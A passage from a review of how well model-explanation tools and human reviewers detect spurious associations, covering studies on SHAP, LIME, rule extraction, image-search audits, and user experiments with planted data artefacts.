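In *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) focused on false alarms and included tabular data. They call it "explanatory inversion" when an explanation singles out an input because it correlates with the prediction, even though the model didn't use that input to make the prediction.

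Their tabular data had six inputs, and the outcome depended on only two of them:

> *y* = *x*₁ · sin(*x*₁) · log(1 + |*x*₂|) + noise

The other four inputs were irrelevant during training. The researchers then replaced one of them in the test data with a multiple of the outcome plus noise. This input had not been useful to the models during training, so a good explanation should still leave it out.

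They combine two quantities into an inversion score:

> inversion score = √((*R*² + (1 − *F*)²) / 2)

*R* measures how closely changes in the attributions follow changes in the model's output. *F* measures faithfulness, the degree to which the attributions go to inputs that change the prediction when altered. A score of 0 is best and 1 is worst. The table also gives alignment, the similarity between the attributions and the inputs' true importance. All figures are percentages.

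| Model | Tool | Inversion score | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SHAP | 24.0 → 38.2 | 88.6 → 83.3 |
| Random forest | LIME | 21.8 → 39.9 | 85.9 → 81.4 |
| Support vector machine | SHAP | 23.8 → 38.8 | 88.2 → 84.7 |
| Support vector machine | LIME | 24.0 → 40.5 | 87.9 → 82.6 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 25.7 → 42.3 | 88.4 → 83.3 |
| Neural network | LIME | 26.8 → 43.6 | 89.1 → 85.2 |

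The false input made every explanation worse. Nearly all of the rise in the inversion score came from *F*, which fell from 67.3% to 47.3% for SHAP on the random forest. Alignment is easier to interpret, and it fell by only four or five points, so the explanations still mostly identified the right inputs. These averages don't show how often the false input ranked first, which an analyst would want to know.

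The false input may also have slightly affected the models' predictions. The models stayed the same when the test data changed, and a neural network trained on four irrelevant inputs will usually give each of them a little weight. Some of the attribution to the false input may therefore have been correct. Computing something like the spurious score for that input would have shown whether the models used it.

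The same thing happened with images and text. A bright pixel in the corner of pictures of squares raised SHAP's inversion score from 46.4% to 62.8%. Adding the word "peach" to most sentences of one class raised SHAP's score from 60.9% to 70.8%, but LIME's score on the same sentences hardly changed (58.0% to 58.5%).

Tan and colleagues propose a repair that nudges each input slightly, recomputes the attributions, and shrinks those that change even though the prediction stays the same. With the false input present, the repair lowered SHAP's inversion score on the random forest from 38.2% to 28.7%. It did not make SHAP less sensitive to the false input, which still raised the score by 14.6 points, compared with 14.2 before the repair.

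### Signals too common to look unusual

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, planted four signals in medical data, each in some cases of a single class. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to photographs of melanoma. They added a timestamp to images of diseased digestive tracts and brightened chest X-rays of enlarged hearts. They also added static to the first second of one channel in heart recordings (ECGs) of patients with a thickened heart wall.

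These tools look for outliers. Some group cases with similar explanations, and others group parts of the network that behave alike. A person then examines the unusual groups and decides whether each reflects valid medicine or a false association.

The researchers found all four planted signals, but they needed more than one tool to do it. Grouping melanoma photographs by their heatmaps revealed the black circle because it is always in the same place. This grouping did not reveal rulers, a real artefact of these photographs, because their position varies. Rulers appeared only when the researchers grouped the photographs by the network's internal calculations. The extra brightness was hard to see in the map of the network's parts but easy to find by grouping cases.

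The timestamp and the static exposed a weakness in the whole approach. A signal that a model uses for much of a class may not look like an outlier, because using it is normal for that class. For such signals, the paper recommends a tool that summarises the typical ways the model reaches a prediction. RuleExplorer's anomaly score has the same weakness.

The researchers found all four signals, which is encouraging, but they tried several tools and had planted the signals themselves. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have to choose a tool and then judge every outlier, including the harmless ones. Heatmaps can also mislead at this stage. The models responded mainly to the edge of the black circle, so the heatmap covered only part of this artefact.

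Once a person has recognised an artefact in a few images, finding the rest is easier. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the network's internal calculations to rank all the images by how likely they were to contain the artefact. Some of the top-ranked chest X-rays showed pacemakers that nobody had labelled.

### Rules about text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) comes closest to testing the kind of rules described in earlier sections. The program writes if-then rules about text, measures their coverage and precision, and tests whether a classifier relies on them. It looks for associations that already exist in the data, so there is no complete list of correct answers, but earlier research on the same data provides a partial list.

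The main data set, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. A model has to predict whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Earlier studies found that models learn shortcuts, such as predicting "contradicts" when the second sentence includes a word like "never".

The language model GPT-4o reads batches of pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any pair. On MNLI it proposed 625. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The program then tested each pattern's association with the labels, corrected for multiple tests with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and kept the ten patterns with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision. Five of them were:

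| Pattern → label | Coverage | Precision (recorded labels) | Change in probability when removed | Reliance confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words → follows | 76% | 39% | −15.0 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in second sentence → contradicts | 20% | 53% | −7.9 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long → neither | 5% | 60% | −11.1 points | BERT and RoBERTa |
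| "Is" or similar in first, "no" or "none" in second → contradicts | 2% | 72% | −6.8 points | BERT only |
| "Always" or similar in first, "never" or similar in second → contradicts | 0.4% | 83% | −7.4 points | Neither |

(The paper defines coverage as the share of one label's pairs that contain the pattern. The figures here are shares of all pairs, recalculated on the basis that each label makes up a third of the sample.)

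In these five rows, precision rises as coverage falls. The broadest rule's precision is only six percentage points above the 33% base rate, yet removing its pattern had the largest effect on the models' predictions. The most precise rule is the only one whose influence the tests could not confirm, and an analyst who sorted the list by precision would start with it.

### The screening test and the edits

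Two tests separate patterns in the data from patterns that a model uses. The screening test uses pairs in which the cue and the true label conflict, such as a pair whose second sentence contains "never" but follows from the first. If a model relies on "never", it should wrongly predict "contradicts" more often for these pairs than for pairs without the word. A pattern passes if the difference is significant at the 1% level.

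In the second test, GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the rewrite. Reliance counts as confirmed if the edits lower the predicted probability of the associated label by more than three points on average and the drop is significant at the 1% level.

| Data | Model | Passed the screen | Confirmed by edits |
|---|---|---|---|
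| MNLI | BERT | 10 of 10 | 9 |
| MNLI | RoBERTa | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | BERT | 8 | 0 |

The screen takes few resources to run, but it removed nothing on MNLI and, if the edits are right, was wrong about all eight patterns on the film reviews. To see how this can happen, suppose 200 favourable reviews contain the word "terrible" and a model misreads 30 of them as unfavourable (15%), while it misreads 100 of 2,000 favourable reviews without the word (5%). The difference is 5.7 standard errors, so the pattern passes easily. But a favourable review that contains "terrible" is probably mixed, and the model may be responding to the other complaints in it. Analysts who test rules on tabular data face the same problem, because cases where a rule's prediction conflicts with the recorded outcome are rarely typical in other respects.

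The edits are better evidence, but they also have weaknesses. A reviewer checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and judged that five no longer fit their original label, for example because "never" had become "rarely". If the model's probability for the old label fell by 80 points in each of those five, that alone would lower the average by eight points, as much as the whole effect of negation. The results for RoBERTa suggest that the real distortion was smaller. RoBERTa is the more accurate model and was tested on the same edits, but for three of the patterns its average change was too small to count. That would be unlikely if the edits had often changed the meaning.

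The test of the "always"/"never" rule was also inconclusive, so it is fairer to call the rule "not confirmed" than "not used". Its average effect of 7.4 points was larger than that of two rules that the edits confirmed for BERT. But the test had only 27 edited pairs and, by the paper's calculation, a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured. Tests of narrow rules in a table of loans will often be inconclusive too.

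For the film reviews, the researchers expected no confirmed patterns, because words like "terrible" are part of what the task measures. Each edit had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so it presumably replaced one harsh word with another. The result shows that the model does not depend on a particular word, but not how often the method would falsely flag a pattern that a model ignores.

The closest result to a detection rate comes from a data set of online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. Annotators had also marked mentions of eight identity groups, which models tend to associate with toxicity. The program had no access to these marks, but its ten patterns covered six of the eight groups, all except "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words found none of the groups, because its top ten words were all insults.

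### Unexpected associations in image search

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, study models that score how well an image matches a text query. Their tool needs no labels and no list of suspects. It writes a caption for every image, extracts the objects and descriptions that the captions mention, and compares how common each one is among the top-ranked images and among all the images:

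> shift = share of top-ranked images with the feature − share of all images with the feature

It reports features whose shift is statistically significant and, by default, at least five percentage points. For example, when one model ranked photographs of faces for the query "good", it placed smiling people disproportionately high.

To test the tool with a known answer, the researchers turned half of a set of television photographs grey and searched for "expensive" with CLIP, a widely used model. None of the top 20 images was grey, which would happen by chance about once in a million searches. The tool ranked "black-and-white" as the feature with the largest shift. After the researchers removed the black-and-white component from the query, grey images appeared about as often as they should.

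Adebayo and colleagues altered the training data, but here CLIP had already learned the association, and the test only created conditions in which it could appear. The detection rate is one out of one, based on a single search with a single model.

A second test used Waterbirds, a data set whose training images mostly show water birds against water and land birds against land. The tool extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the test images. This shows that the captions mention backgrounds, as the tool requires, but a word's frequency is not evidence that a model relies on what the word describes.

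The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but it does report whether shifts found in one collection of faces also appeared in another. Of the 15 shifts that the tool could check this way, 14 had the same direction in the second collection, and eight were also at least five points there. The other seven shrank, one from 6.1 points to 0.4.

The most prominent figure in the paper is an average AUROC (another name for the AUC explained earlier) of 0.93. The researchers took the 16 features with the largest shifts for each query and trained a classifier to predict from them which images would rank in the top 5%. The 0.93 shows that the features together describe the model's ranking well, but it isn't a detection rate. It doesn't measure how many of the features are false associations or how many false associations are missing from the list.

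Captions contain mistakes, and the paper shows how these affect the result. If the captioning program mentions a feature in a share *α* of the images that have it and a share *β* of those that don't, then on average:

> observed shift = (*α* − *β*) × true shift

With *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, a true shift of 20 points appears as a shift of 10 points. The direction is right as long as *α* is larger than *β*, but the formula assumes that the captions are equally good for the top-ranked images and for the rest. Suppose 10% of the people in each set wear a tie, and the program mentions 90% of the ties in the top-ranked images, because those images are clearer, but only 40% of the ties overall. The tool would report a shift of five points even though there is no true shift.

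### What carries over to rule summaries

None of these six studies plants an association in a table's training data and then scores whether a rule summary includes it. The closest is the earlier experiment on Anchor and MinSetCover, which used artificial models that each consisted of one rule, but it tested whether the extracted rules were correct, not whether they revealed a false association.

Heatmaps failed on unknown tags partly because an auditor has to choose which images to look at. A rule summary is based on counts over all the cases, so it can include a planted column even if nobody thought to look for it. This is a good reason to expect rules to do better than heatmaps on unknown signals, but none of these studies tested that.

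A table can also contain a signal that, like background blur, no condition can express. If a clerk had rounded the loan amounts of good borrowers to the nearest hundred marks, a model with the right inputs could learn this, but no rule of the form "amount at most 2,000" would describe it. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the same limit in their program, which can't find a shortcut that it can't write as a line of code.

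A direct test would be cheap to run. An analyst could add an invented column, "form version", to the corrected German data and give version B to 90% of the good loans and 10% of the bad ones. The rule "version B, therefore good" would have a coverage of 66% and a precision of 95.5% on the recorded outcomes. The analyst would then:

1. Train 100 models on these data and 100 on a copy with the versions shuffled among the loans.
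2. Measure each model's spurious score, keeping models above 0.85 as reliant and models below 0.1 as normal.
3. Extract ten rules from every model that remains.
4. Count how many reliant models have a rule that names the form version (the detection rate) and how many normal ones do (the false-alarm rate).

If all 100 reliant models remained and 80 had such a rule, the 95% interval for the detection rate would be about 72% to 88%.

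Two variations would make the test more realistic. In the first, version B appears on only 5% of the good loans and none of the bad ones, which gives the rule a coverage of 3.5%. A summary with a minimum coverage of 10% can't detect this association. In the second, the extra column is closely correlated with an input that the model uses, as email addresses were with age at the invented bank. Shuffled columns rarely produce false alarms, so this variation is a harder test of whether a rule summary names the wrong input.

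| Study | Data | Was the signal known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | X-rays and dog photographs | Tested both ways | Known tags and stripes detected, blur mostly not; unknown signals not reliably detected |
| Cardozo and colleagues | Drawings of simple shapes | Not described, but the classifier trained on the same signal | 71% to 89% accuracy on one image set, 57% to 100% on the other; chance is 50% |
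| Tan and colleagues | Tables, images and text | Yes, and added only after training | Attributions got worse in all 15 comparisons; in tables, alignment fell by 3.5 to 5.4 points |
| Pahde and colleagues | Medical images and ECGs | Yes, to the researchers | All four planted signals found, but by different tools |
| Ravuru and Srivastava | Text | No; the associations occurred naturally | Edits confirmed 9 of 10 rules for BERT and 6 of 10 for RoBERTa; six of eight identity groups found |
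| Parent and colleagues | Image search | Not to the tool | The one inserted signal found; no false-alarm rate |

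## How often people notice a false association

A tool can display a false association clearly and still fail if no one notices it, recognises it as false and objects. Adebayo and colleagues, whose automatic measures appear in the previous section, also tested whether people do this, using 200 participants. They randomly split the participants into two groups and warned only one that the models might rely on false signals.

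Participants judged models that sort photographs of dogs by breed. Some models were normal and others relied on a planted signal. The predictions came with heatmaps, concept scores, a ranking of training examples or, in the control condition, nothing else. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before, and about a quarter had no familiarity with the field. The median ratings were:

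| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### What a one-point drop means

Participants who were not warned rated the faulty model 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three explanations. The paper reports all three drops as statistically significant but concludes that no method led unwarned participants to reject the model conclusively. That conclusion is fair, because 3 is the middle of the scale and a company could easily deploy a model that its reviewers rated 3.

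The drop means different things for different explanations. Participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores still gave the normal model a 4, so they distinguished the two models to some extent. Participants who saw training examples gave both models a 3, which looks more like general caution than a sign that they noticed the false association.

The medians also don't show how much people disagreed. Five reviewers who rate a model 1, 1, 3, 4 and 4 have a median of 3, and so do five reviewers who all give it a 3. Two people in the first group have seen a serious problem, which a company could catch by asking several reviewers and following up any very low rating. This wouldn't work with the second group, because everyone is mildly doubtful and nobody gives a very low rating.

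The lowest median rating of the faulty model, a 2, came from participants who had both a warning and concept scores, and it is the only rating the paper counts as a rejection. But the warning lowered this group's ratings of both models by a point, so the gap between them stayed at one point. On these medians, the warning made people stricter but no better at telling the models apart. The warning didn't help on its own either, because warned participants with no explanation rated the faulty model above the normal one.

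### Seeing the problem without rejecting the model

An earlier experiment suggests that people can notice a false association and still hesitate to reject the model. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods, and used the same five-point scale.

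| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

For the model that relied on the background, most testers said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With Integrated Gradients, testers gave this model the same median rating as the normal model, even though the method's heatmaps did highlight planted backgrounds in a separate measurement.

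Testers gave much firmer judgments about the model trained on wrong labels and about two others, one that had lost the trained weights in its top layer and one that was shown breeds it hadn't been trained on. In all three cases they relied mainly on the predictions, which were visibly wrong. Predictions often don't reveal a false association, because they are correct as long as the association holds. The researchers also point out that people can judge a dog's breed for themselves, and may behave differently in a task they know nothing about. A loan officer can't tell from an application that the predicted outcome is wrong.

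The most encouraging result comes from an older paper, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to answer "wolf" whenever the picture had snow or a light area at the bottom.

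The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. The model got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same ten pictures with explanations that highlighted the areas that led to each prediction.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
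|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but the experiment had no control group. Some students might have thought of snow because they saw the same pictures and answered the same questions a second time. The task was also easier than a real audit. Both of the model's mistakes suggested that it relied on snow, and 12 students had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation. An auditor of a credit model would rarely receive ten cases that included two mistakes that were this informative.

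Another experiment in the same paper is closer to reviewing rules, because participants judged words instead of heatmaps. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, relying partly on authors' names and message headers. The researchers asked online workers with no machine learning expertise to mark words that the classifier should not use. Each worker saw ten explanations, each containing ten words. The researchers then retrained the classifier without the marked words and had new workers repeat the task, for three rounds in all.

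With the better method of choosing which posts to explain, the workers removed an average of 200 words. At least half of the workers chose 174 of these, and all of them chose 68. Three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and produced a classifier that did much better on web pages from other sources. These workers had an easier job than the dog testers, because an author's name obviously has nothing to do with religious belief and the instructions told them to look for words that did not belong. The paper reports the gain in accuracy but not how many useful words the workers deleted by mistake.

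### Planted problems in a table

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested data scientists on tabular data. They altered the Adult census data, in which the task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model. Six of them used the risk curves of a generalised additive model, and five used SHAP plots. They then answered questions that directed them to each problem:

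| Problem | What there was to notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | The age of 10% of the high earners had become 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were separate categories | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Two columns contained the same information about education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary ranges | Working hours came in ranges with no particular justification | 3 of 11 |
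| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data may not work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases | Twenty wrong predictions are not enough to show how to improve a model | 8 of 11 |

The last two problems were general questions of judgement, and most participants answered them well. The other four were in the data, and participants noticed them on only 11 of 44 occasions (25%). This figure may be too high, because Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more testing. They also asked participants about the column that contained the error, which nobody does in ordinary work.

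The missing ages are the closest match to the errors in the German credit data. Written as a rule, the pattern would be "age 38, therefore high income", an unexpected association caused by a data artefact. The plots showed a clear spike at 38, but seven of the 11 participants raised no concern about it. With so few people, the 95% interval for the share who would notice runs from about 15% to 65%. The participants were also confident, rating their understanding of the plots 5.6 and the reasonableness of the explanations 5.0 on average, on a scale of 1 to 7.

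A survey of 197 people with experience in machine learning then tested how people respond to an explanation that makes no sense. About half saw the normal plots. For the rest, the researchers rearranged the names of the inputs so that the least important ones appeared at the top. People who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no less confident in the explanations and did not rate the model as significantly less ready to deploy. As in the dog experiments, people had some doubts but seldom objected. Over the whole survey, 18.3% of participants gave low ratings for readiness and 14.2% were neutral, so about two thirds favoured deployment.

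### Clinicians who reviewed every curve

The participants in these experiments had no responsibility for the models they judged. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a model reviewed by people who knew both the hospital and its data. The model predicts which patients will return to intensive care, or die, within three days of leaving it. Like the additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the pneumonia patients in 2015, it adds up separate risk functions, with 80 curves for single inputs and five functions for pairs of inputs.

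Two senior physicians and the model's developer examined all 85 curves in four hours, or about three minutes per curve. They agreed on four possible problems beforehand, and a curve could have more than one.

| Problem | Curves with the problem | Of these, removed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect impossible to interpret | 17 | 10 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Artefact of how the data arose | 8 | 6 |
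| Reproduces unfair differences in care | 0 | 0 |

In total, the reviewers found problems with 33 curves (39%) and removed 18 (21%). They kept a curve unless the problem was clear and affected many patients, so seven curves that contradicted medical knowledge stayed in the model. They also kept the curve for age, which has a peak in risk at 60 with no obvious explanation.

The reviewers' best discovery concerned a blood-clotting test. The hospital had changed how it measured the test in 2019, so five curves learned from older data would be wrong for new patients. The reviewers recognised the change when they saw charts of how the test values were distributed. An outsider who didn't know about the new procedure would probably have missed it, because the curves themselves don't look medically absurd.

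The reviewers made each decision together, so there is no measure of how far they agreed. Hegselmann and colleagues expect that separate teams would often disagree, because the criterion for removal was vague. If two clinicians rated the curves independently before discussing them, their agreement could be measured with a statistic such as Cohen's *κ*.

It is also unclear how many of the 18 curves were really false, because nobody had planted errors, so there was no list of correct answers. The paper suggests that the review improved the model, but the rise in AUC from 0.646 to 0.680 came from dropping the five pairs. A version with all 80 single-input curves and no pairs had already reached 0.681, so removing 13 single-input curves made almost no difference.

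### Why people miss or misjudge an association

Many reviewers don't know what to look for. One of the data scientists told Kaur and colleagues, "If I go in without a hypothesis, it's hard to evaluate" the tool's output. A vague warning doesn't solve this, since warned participants with heatmaps still gave ratings of 3. Concept activation may have worked better because it tests one named suspicion at a time. Writing down an expectation for each input lets reviewers test rules the same way, because they can check something specific, such as whether people without an account do worse, instead of looking for anything odd.

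When people notice something odd, they often invent a reason for it. One data scientist said of the spike at age 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A survey participant accepted that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit, although an inheritance is not a salary. Another participant saw the rearranged plots and still made up a story about a married, college-educated, private-sector worker that "makes actual sense". The intensive care reviewers also reported that they tended to construct explanations for curves without clear evidence.

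A polished or popular tool makes this worse. One participant reasoned that SHAP is publicly available and so "must be doing something right". Yet at most 5.6% of people in the survey could accurately describe the score on any of the three kinds of plot, and about half misunderstood it completely. Some expected the tools to check for social bias automatically, which neither tool does. People with more experience in machine learning read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

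The type of display also matters. Survey participants read the additive model's curves more accurately than the SHAP plots, and with less effort. They were also more sceptical of the model when the input names were in the wrong places. If-then rules may be even easier to read, but Kaur and colleagues did not test them. The intensive care team relied more on the model when a curve was hard to interpret, so difficulty does not always make people more careful. Even a careful reader can miss a false association, because a high-fidelity rule summary can omit an input that the model depends on.

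Some associations look wrong only to people who know the subject. Anyone can see that snow does not make a dog a wolf, but it took hospital staff to recognise the change in the clotting test. Similarly, the trader who tried RuleExplorer objected to the volatility rules because of what they knew about the market.

### Three experts and a new display

The evaluation of XALIGN, which displays rule counts beside feature attributions, shows how hard it is to find reviewers who know both the subject and the method. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues recruited two visualisation experts and one meteorologist. In separate sessions, they thought aloud while using the tool on a model of weather data, then rated several statements about it.

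All three agreed that they could identify the features behind a prediction and that the display would help them avoid trusting a model too much. Only one agreed that they understood why the model had made its prediction, and the other two were unsure. The meteorologist, the only one who knew the weather data well, had the most trouble relating the rules to the attributions.

Three people are enough to find faults in a design, since a problem that affects a third of users has a 70% chance of affecting at least one of the three. These participants wanted to compare the model's three classes side by side, so the researchers added a view for this but have not yet evaluated it.

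Three people are too few to measure how often a tool works. Even when all three agree, the 95% interval for the share of similar experts who would agree runs from 29% to 100%. Responses to the statement about trust also measure opinions of the tool rather than how often people notice false associations, and the data scientists who overlooked the spike at 38 were confident in their own understanding. A stronger test would be to plant a false association in the weather data and count how many meteorologists find it with XALIGN and how many find it with an ordinary list of rules.
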